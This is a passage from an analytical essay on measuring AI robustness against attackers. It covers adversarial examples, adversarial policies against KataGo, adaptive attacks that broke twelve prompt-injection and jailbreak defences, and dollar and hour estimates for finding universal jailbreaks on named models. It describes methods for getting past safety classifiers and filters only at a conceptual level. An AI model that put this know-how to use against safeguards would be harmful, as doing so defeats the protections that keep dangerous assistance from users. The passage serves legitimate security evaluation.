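Here N is the number of word pieces in the answer and c is an allowance that the developer chooses. If the draft fails this check, the system tries again, up to T times, and then refuses. An answer that passes has a probability of at most c^N × G(y) on each try, so

probability that the system outputs y ≤ T × c^N × G(y)

The right-hand side does not contain x. Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 word pieces and G gives them an average probability of one in 1,000 each, so that the whole answer has probability 10⁻⁶⁰ under G. With c = 100 and one try, the system outputs this answer with probability at most 10⁻²⁰, whatever the attacker writes. The mechanism that Wolf and colleagues describe cannot raise the bound, because G does not receive the prompt.

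The bound is useful only when G assigns very low probability to the bad answers. That is realistic for a bot that answers questions about parcels, but a general-purpose assistant has no topics that can be ruled out this way, since the same knowledge of chemistry serves honest and dishonest users. The bound also would not stop a medical chatbot from giving bad medical advice, which might be quite likely under G.

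### Checking what the AI produces

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more general way around the problem. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can be about the AI itself or about each output as it appears, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow verification both before and during operation. They credit Eric Drexler with the earlier idea of separating the people or programs that set a problem from those that solve it and those that check the solution.

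Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries are an example of checking outputs. Nobody proved anything about Claude itself, which may be as easy to jailbreak as Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies. But an attacker with complete control of Claude still couldn't get a false proof past a correct proof checker. The attacker would do better to alter the specification so that Claude proved something useless. Chaudhuri and colleagues guarded against a similar danger by having people guide the writing of specifications and accepting only proofs that matched the approved specification.

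This approach works best when the output is something like a program, because a short mathematical description can capture its effects. The world model for Claude's proofs describes a processor and part of an operating system. For a chatbot's advice, the world model would have to include what the user already knows and whom else they have asked, and predict what they do with the advice. Somebody could split a dangerous request into ten innocent questions and ask ten different chatbots, and each answer would pass any check of that answer alone.

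## How far searching for failures beats sampling for them

The proposals for dealing with attackers disagree partly about whether rare failures are also hard to find. If they are, a very low probability of failure on demand (pfd) gives some protection even against people looking for failures. The program with a faulty 32-bit constant took billions of tries, 32 tries or one try to break, depending on what the attacker knew, but that program was hypothetical. Researchers have since tested real image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models, both by sampling inputs at random and by searching for failures.

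### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for small changes that would maximize its error. They found changes that a person could hardly perceive. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

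The search works because a network's output usually varies smoothly with the colour values of the picture. An attacker can therefore use calculus to compute the gradient, a list of how much raising each colour value would increase or decrease the network's error. Computing it takes only a few times as much work as classifying the picture once. The attacker then knows how to change all the colour values at once, whereas a tester who draws pictures at random learns only whether the network got each one right.

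Many early defences interfered with the gradient without removing the errors. For example, if a program rounds the colour values before classifying a picture, its output changes only in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker how to change the picture. Standard attacks failed against such defences, which made the defences look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and got past seven of them.

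*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 only one approach had given image classifiers meaningful robustness. That approach is adversarial training in which the developer computes fresh attacks throughout training, and it protects only against the kinds of change that the developer used. In the 2026 verification competition, the verifier rarely ran out of time on changes of up to 8/255, so it must have found a change that fooled even the better network on about a fifth of the small colour photographs. Networks trained without regard to proofs do better against known attacks, but someone may still find a stronger attack.

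### Why errors lie so close

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors so close to ordinary pictures are unsurprising. The same networks also make mistakes on pictures with random noise, and simple geometry connects the two kinds of error.

Take a picture with n colour values and add noise to it as in randomised smoothing, with standard deviation s. Let m be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If a flat boundary separates the right answers from the wrong ones, the formula for the certified radius, with 1 − m in place of p, gives its distance d from the original picture:

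d = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this component is a single draw from a normal distribution, however large n is.

If the network gets one noisy copy in a million wrong, the distance d to the nearest error is 4.75s. The noise has a component in each of the n dimensions, so its typical length is s√n, or about 388s for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. The nearest error is therefore about 82 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

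Better reliability barely changes this. At an error rate of one in a trillion, the nearest error is 7.03s away, less than 1.5 times the previous distance. By the rule of three, testers would need to try about three trillion noisy copies without finding an error to demonstrate that rate.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula needs more support. Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all sets of errors that the noise hits with a given probability below one half, the set behind a flat boundary is furthest from the noisy copies. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within s × Φ⁻¹(1 − m) of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has.

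The theorem applies to noisy copies of a picture, not to the original. Suppose a network fails only on copies that the noise has moved unusually far, such as more than 391s. It misclassifies about one copy in a million, and a typical copy is about 3s from an error, but the original is 391s from the nearest one. Such a network is geometrically possible, so Ford and colleagues tested real ones. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest to the original. Most distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary.

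One of the pictures shows a panda. With s at 0.08, the noisy copies were about 31 away from the original, and the network classified 0.1% of them as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest picture classified as a poodle is 0.246 from the original. The search found one at 0.189. It also found a picture at 0.024 that the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur.

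These results also give some support to people who prefer average-case figures. Training a network on noisy pictures moved the nearest errors further away, and adversarial training reduced mistakes in noise. Several defences that had failed against better attacks did no better in noise than an undefended network, so a quick random test could have exposed them. But resistance to small changes does not always come with accuracy in noise. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes, yet its accuracy in noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

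### Close by and easy to find

An error can be close to a picture and still be almost impossible to hit by chance. An attacker might know that there is an error 4.75s away, but not in which direction, and try random changes ten times as long. The part of such a change that points toward the boundary is typically about 0.12s. It would have to be 39 times larger to reach the error, which will practically never happen. Noise at full strength does produce an error once in a million tries, but the picture is then visibly noisy.

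If the boundary is flat, the gradient points straight at it, so one calculation replaces the search. An attacker who cannot compute the gradient but can see the network's confidence in each answer can estimate it by changing one colour value at a time. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original. An attacker who sees only the final answer learns less from each query and needs a different method.

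Rare failures are hard to find when a near miss looks the same as any other miss, as with guesses at a cipher's key. But a neural network's confidence usually falls gradually as an image is changed towards one it misclassifies, and an attacker can use that fall to guide the search. Two systems with the same probability of failure on demand can therefore take very different amounts of effort to break, depending largely on how much an attacker can learn from each system about where its failures are.

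### Playing chess three ways

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) allow a direct comparison by using both sampling and searching to test the same system for a clearly defined failure. They trained small language models on lists of chess moves and had them play Black against an opponent that could make only legal moves. A model fails if it ever makes an illegal move.

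They chose White's moves in several ways. One was to play the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability, and another was to play legal moves at random. A third was to search for the legal move that made the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply. This search looks only one move ahead but needs access to the model's probabilities. The table gives the share of games with an illegal move for models trained in the standard way on random games.

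| Games in training | White plays the model's likeliest moves | White plays at random | White searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 41.9% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 40.8% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 17.2% | 67.3% | 97.2% |

Twenty times as much training data cut the failure rate by more than half when White followed the model's expectations, but made almost no difference against the search. A developer who tracked only the first column would therefore see much more progress than one who tracked only the last, although both would be right about the opponent they had in mind.

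Searching can also find fewer failures than sampling. Balogh and Jelasity tried a search based on a probe, a small program that reads the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. White chose the moves that made this reading most wrong. Against the model trained on 10 million games, this produced an illegal move in only 54.1% of games, fewer than random play did. Apparently the model did not use the information that the probe was reading, so the probe's errors were a poor guide for the search. When a search finds few failures, the system may be robust, but the tester may also have searched for the wrong thing.

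The advantage can also be modest. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied attackers that block some of a program's actions in simple poker games and other tasks. In the smallest game of one poker family, with 50 states, an attacker that chose which actions to block did 2.2 times as much harm as random blocking. In the largest, with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much. If this pattern continues, tests on small problems will understate what an attacker can do to a large system, but two sizes of one game are weak evidence that it will.

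### Questions selected because a model failed them

Some tests lie between sampling and search. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

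The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The average for the five was 85.8%.

Neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary use, because the questions are not a sample of what users ask. Nor is either figure a worst case, because the search for difficult questions used mostly older models, and nobody later searched for questions that the newest models would fail. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the search had ended, so for them the exam works like an attack designed for one network and tried on another. Many failures still carried over. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

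The pattern of mistakes would help such a search. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each try had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would get sixteen in a row right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time, so an attacker who found one of these questions could rely on it to cause a mistake again.

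Variants of a question, however, behaved almost like separate questions. Failing one only slightly raised a model's chance of failing the next. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If further variants were independent and equally difficult, trying 100 of them would give a 92% chance of finding at least one that the model could not answer reliably. Ordinary rewording would probably find failures less often, because Kelly and colleagues also kept variants only if a model had failed them.

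People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which was lower than the best models' rate on the whole exam. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people would be consistent over sixteen answers.

### A Go program that loses to a bad player

Programs that play the board game Go are good candidates for systems made robust by strong average performance. An attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs train against opponents that play to win. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, plays far better than any human.

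Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

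Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 2,223 days on one common data-centre graphics processor. The attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

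The attacker played Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but its peculiar kind of weak play made KataGo fail. Testers hoping to find failures by making tests harder would naturally have brought in stronger opponents instead. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

Once someone had found the failure, exploiting it took very little effort. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacking program did much worse against Go programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though people later used the trick to beat both.

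### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested the repaired program and two other defences by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

For the second defence, the researchers alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo won nearly all its games against every earlier attacker at ordinary search levels. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, because some people thought the old type judged groups of stones too locally to recognise a large ring.

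| Program | Search steps per move | Win rate of the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the nine-round row used 26% as much computing as the program it attacked. Another attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, used less than 5%. It won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 search steps per move, enough for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

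The defences made attacks harder but not impossible. The program needed little computing to learn to beat a known attacker, and in the nine-round experiment the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defences. But what the program learned did not carry over well from one ring to another, even when the differences looked trivial to a human. Wang and colleagues had thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks impractical, and these results leave that possibility open.

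*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates between the two types. The network substantially reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.4%. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable, and note that they tested it on a set of known ring positions. Such a test is not enough to show robustness, because KataGo's developers also stopped the known attack and new attackers still got through.

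### Twelve defences for language models

Developers have often tested language model defences on fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the original reports on these defences had given attack success rates near zero.

Their automatic attacks proposed an input, scored the system's response and used the score to choose the next input. The success rates in the table give the share of test cases in which an attack worked, except for Data Sentinel, where the researchers measured how well the model performed the attacker's task instead of its own.

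| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
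| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter inputs with a separate detector | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | filters inputs with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks inputs with a hidden test task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

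Fixed attacks succeeded far less often than adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks themselves against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and measured success rates as low as 1%.

Part of the difference could come from making more attempts rather than better ones. One of the automatic methods made 32 runs of five attempts for each target, or 160 attempts in total. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier attempts. A stricter comparison would have tried the same number of random variations of the old attacks on each target.

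But there is also direct evidence of learning. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early attempts all scored badly. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them until one exploited the details of the defence. Independent attempts at a constant success rate would not produce such a jump in scores.

The two MELON figures separate the effects of learning from repeated tries and knowing how the defence works. Researchers call both kinds of attacker "adaptive", so *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, calls the first "iterative-adaptive" and the second "defense-adaptive". An attacker who only learned from tries succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases. Knowing the published design raised this to 95%, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

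One defence has done better against attackers who learn from repeated tries. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model together with an attacker that keeps improving, much as Tseng and colleagues did for Go. The success rates of three standard jailbreaking methods fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, from 48.8% to 10.0%, and from 61.6% to 25.3%. These improvements fit the experience with images, where only training against fresh attacks has helped much. But the three methods were general ones that nobody had adapted to this defence. In Go, a program trained this way also beat the attackers it had already faced, then lost to new ones.

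Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants found a way past every defence they faced. On a set of cases that both tried, the automatic search succeeded on 69% and the participants together succeeded on all of them. Automatic search therefore missed failures that people could find, so its low success rate against a defence is weaker evidence that the defence works than it seems.

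The experiments do not show how much effort a typical attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Their attacks on the filters also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a real service might hide. They argue that a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. That standard is sensible for a system that a government might attack, but casual attackers may not be willing to run a cluster for a day. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

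## Whether testers' hours and dollars predict what real attackers will need

Governments and AI developers now publish how much effort skilled testers needed to get past a model's safeguards. Most of these figures are for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons, so an attacker who has one can keep using it. The figures come closer than anything else to the effort to breach that Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure. But the testers are employees, contractors and prize-seekers, and the public needs to know how much effort criminals and spies would need.

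### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute, a government body, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading model, and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

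Each of these times is a single observation, and luck affects it. If the two models were equally hard to break and the time to a jailbreak followed an exponential distribution, the second time would be at least 42 times the first in only one of every 43 such pairs. The improvement is therefore probably real, although we can't tell from two observations whether it was tenfold or a hundredfold. But the institute had studied more than 30 systems, and if it picked these two for their contrast, luck becomes a more plausible explanation.

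The two times also cover different work. On the first model, the testers used an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time its inventor spent. On the second, they had to invent an attack, and someone who learned it from them might also need only minutes.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported more jailbreak times from his team at the institute. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes, and others' took about five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

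The differences mostly follow what developers chose to protect. Several had added separate programs that screen for biological requests, which do nothing to stop requests for help with fraud. The UK AI Security Institute found that general ability mattered little in a public attack competition, where a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. An effort figure therefore applies to one model and one kind of request, and a developer who quotes the figure for biological requests as if it covered the whole model may be overstating its resistance thirtyfold.

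### A price for a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured effort in dollars. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They tried 1,000 that a program assembled at random and 500 that one experienced tester chose.

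The full test had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on 8 requests per domain and then on 24, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half of them.

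| Model | Developer | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 in every domain |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. One person's experience therefore made each candidate 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini, even though the expert had not tailored the candidates to either model.

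The dollar figures describe an attacker who draws candidates at random. This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests, drops it unless at least 4 succeed, and confirms the survivors on 103. The estimate is a product of four numbers:

cost = (price per attempt) × (attempts per candidate) × (candidates per success) × (correction for near-duplicates)

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the text that the model reads and writes. If a share s of candidates passes the screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

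8 + s × (103 − 8)

When one candidate in ten passes, this comes to 17.5 attempts, about a sixth of the number an attacker would need to test every candidate in full.

The attacker needs 103 requests because small samples cannot separate a reliable jailbreak from a mediocre one. With 103 requests, a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75% has at most about a 5% chance of passing a strict test, and one whose rate is 85% has about an 80% chance. Timm and colleagues did not run this test because they had only 72 requests per domain. They instead calculated each candidate's chance of passing from its measured success rate, after reducing any rate below 90%. A candidate that worked on exactly 75% of requests would pass their version of the test a little over a third of the time.

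The expected number of successes in the pool is the sum of every candidate's chance of passing both the screen and the confirmation. If those chances add up to 20 across 1,000 candidates, the attacker goes through 50 candidates per success on average.

The last number is a correction that raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of distinct techniques they use between them, leaving out techniques that every candidate uses. If two jailbreaks use three techniques each and share two, they use four distinct techniques, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. If ten equally good jailbreaks overlap completely, the correction multiplies the cost by ten, as if there were only one. If every pair overlaps by half, it multiplies the cost by 5.5.

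This correction is hard to justify for the attacker they describe, because somebody who draws candidates at random will hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. The correction would make more sense as a measure of how many separate repairs a developer needs, since one repair might stop all ten similar jailbreaks.

### Which parts of the price to trust

The estimates depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends money. Finding the same jailbreaks on the same model can cost 5 to 11 times as much if the attacker skips the screen. Depending on the domain, the cost rises from $102–$206 to $719–$954 on Grok 4.5, and from $307–$581 to $1,900–$6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where random search found nothing on either model.

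The ranking of the models is much steadier. Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the definition of "universal" and the strictness of the confirmation, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They say their estimate assumes access to their own tools, and that for other attackers it indicates relative difficulty rather than a price.

The $58 doesn't include the time skilled people spent building those tools. The dollar figures cover charges for using the model but not wages. The UK AI Security Institute instead counted experts' hours, without the model charges. Littlewood and colleagues wanted effort to combine money, time and skill, but neither measure combines all three.

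Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If four models could all help with the same plan, an attacker needs only enough effort to break the one that is easiest to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, to write many of their test requests. Claude Fable 5's safeguards matter mainly when an attacker needs something that weaker or less protected models cannot do.

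### What the floor of $14,200 covers

No candidate worked well enough on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to count as universal, so the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, replacing the expected number of successes with 3. If none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates would, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

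The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on an attacker's average cost, though they describe it as the least that an attacker will have to spend. An attacker whose average cost is exactly $14,200 has about a 10% chance of succeeding with the first $1,500.

The floor also looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates. When almost every candidate fails the screen, this attacker makes about 8 attempts on each, compared with 103 for an attacker who doesn't screen. Timm and colleagues give a floor of $14,200 for both, but by the published formula, the floor with screening should be about a thirteenth of the floor without it. If $14,200 is right without screening, the floor with screening is about $1,100.

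Neither amount applies to an attacker who uses methods outside the test. The rule of three covers only further random draws from the same pool of fixed combinations of 67 techniques. That pool excludes new techniques and adaptive methods, which improve an attack by studying the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out because they cost too much to run on every request, but noted that they can work particularly well against the most robust models. An attacker who has failed with the standard techniques has good reason to try them. Experiments by Nasr and colleagues suggest that a model's resistance to a fixed pool is weak evidence about what such attackers need.

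Some of the zeros may come from grading errors. Three automated graders judged every response, and people then checked 600 of the responses. The graders missed 24% of those that people counted as successful jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's biological successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67% and would not count as universal. The misses can't have been that even, because ten of the expert's candidates were graded universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, it is less reassuring than it looks that the random search found no biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

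The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are better supported. People read 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks, so the graders are unlikely to have missed many.

The floor for Fable 5 also describes the model as it was in the week of 13 July 2026. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a change made on 7 August to help people with harmless questions cut these handovers for biology by about 85%. The July tests can't show whether the change made biological jailbreaks easier to find.

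### Thousands of hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic protects its models partly with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which 183 people attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. That version refused many harmless questions, so Anthropic built a more usable one and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

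If successes come at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one imply that a success takes at least 1,000 hours on average. One success in 3,700 hours fits that estimate, although the two results came from different versions. But the safeguard lasted only about a week because hundreds of people were attacking it at once, and an effort figure alone could not have predicted how long it would last.

Anthropic has since made the classifiers cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on the new version without finding an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

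Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 covers several groups of testers working on cyberattacks. Some attacked Fable 5 itself, and others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Testers | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | about 1,000 hours | no universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreaks |
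| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours | answers to single harmful questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | about two more days | some steps of longer attacks, but not reliably whole ones |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | five days adapting an earlier attack | a working exploit for one Firefox vulnerability |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 | about 20 hours | no success on a ransomware task |

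The institute's experts got further in two or three days than the public did in 1,000 hours, which contradicts the simple model in which only total effort counts. The public made about 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds, so most of them can't have involved much thought. Skill explains only part of the difference, because people in the bounties could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They also had to complete whole tasks, which is harder than getting an answer to one question.

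The institute's times for Fable 5 do not continue the earlier series, which went from 10 minutes to seven hours, either. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the results were interim, that it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

Anthropic did say it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is close to what Herley asked for, because it specifies a kind of attacker and a period, but it doesn't define a breach. The institute refuted the claim within hours if an answer to a single harmful question counts as a breach, but the claim survived the testing that Anthropic reported if only a universal jailbreak for complete attacks counts.

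### The June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted organisations, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government put both under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June.

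Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called this a minor jailbreak. Many of the less capable models the company tested, which included Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some work that is probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and the company said the Amazon researchers had got into that margin but no further. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. It also reported that government testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

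Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". This figure is an average over requests that use one known technique, and Anthropic does not say how many requests it tried, who wrote them or how much they differed. The figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks new techniques, and attackers who read that the old one now fails will look for another.

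Even for the old technique, the figure does not show whether every attempt has a small chance of getting through or a few requests always get through. Repeating a request helps an attacker only in the first case. Anthropic adds that requests that still get through may produce information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If true, this matters more than the percentage.

A block rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop the technique every time. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

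The Amazon researchers had not found a universal jailbreak, so the episode is consistent with the bounty results. But it shows the limits of measuring only universal jailbreaks. Thousands of submissions and about 1,000 hours of public attacks had suggested that the safeguards would hold, yet the model was taken off the market in three days because of a narrow jailbreak.

### Where different measures agree

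Two other sets of tests help show how useful the effort figures are. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It tries to get another model to complete short hacking tasks over up to 400 turns, and can go back and try again when blocked. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted how many jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a company that collects them, worked on each model.

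| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker completed | 73% | 57% | 5% |
| Known jailbreaks that worked, according to Hall | 130 | 91 | 11 |
| Universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found | not tested | 0 | 0 |

The first two tests rank the models in the same order, even though they use different methods and come from organisations with different interests. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. Timm and colleagues' test cannot separate Opus 4.8 from Fable 5, because a fixed pool of attacks cannot distinguish between models that resist all of them.

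The absolute numbers agree much less closely. Eleven known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, and Hall expected to find more once the suspension ended. Another of Anthropic's testers tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful questions about cyberattacks, and none worked. These results can both be correct if 0DIN counts jailbreaks for less protected subjects or accepts less detailed answers. Another researcher publicly claimed that month to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. Those answers could have come from Opus 4.8, which receives blocked requests.

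None of these tests involved real attackers, and there is very little evidence about them. Timm and colleagues mention lone attackers, terrorist groups and governments that have used AI models, but give no figures for the effort it took them. In its reply to the public claim, Anthropic said a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is useful evidence from real traffic, but the review could have missed breaches, because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also evade the monitoring.

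### Sharing, repairs and bans

Tests measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, but most attackers would copy one. If it takes D hours to find a jailbreak and U hours to use it, and N people share it, the average effort per person is

D/N + U

If 100 people share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search time works out to about four minutes per person. It falls to nearly zero per person when somebody posts the jailbreak online.

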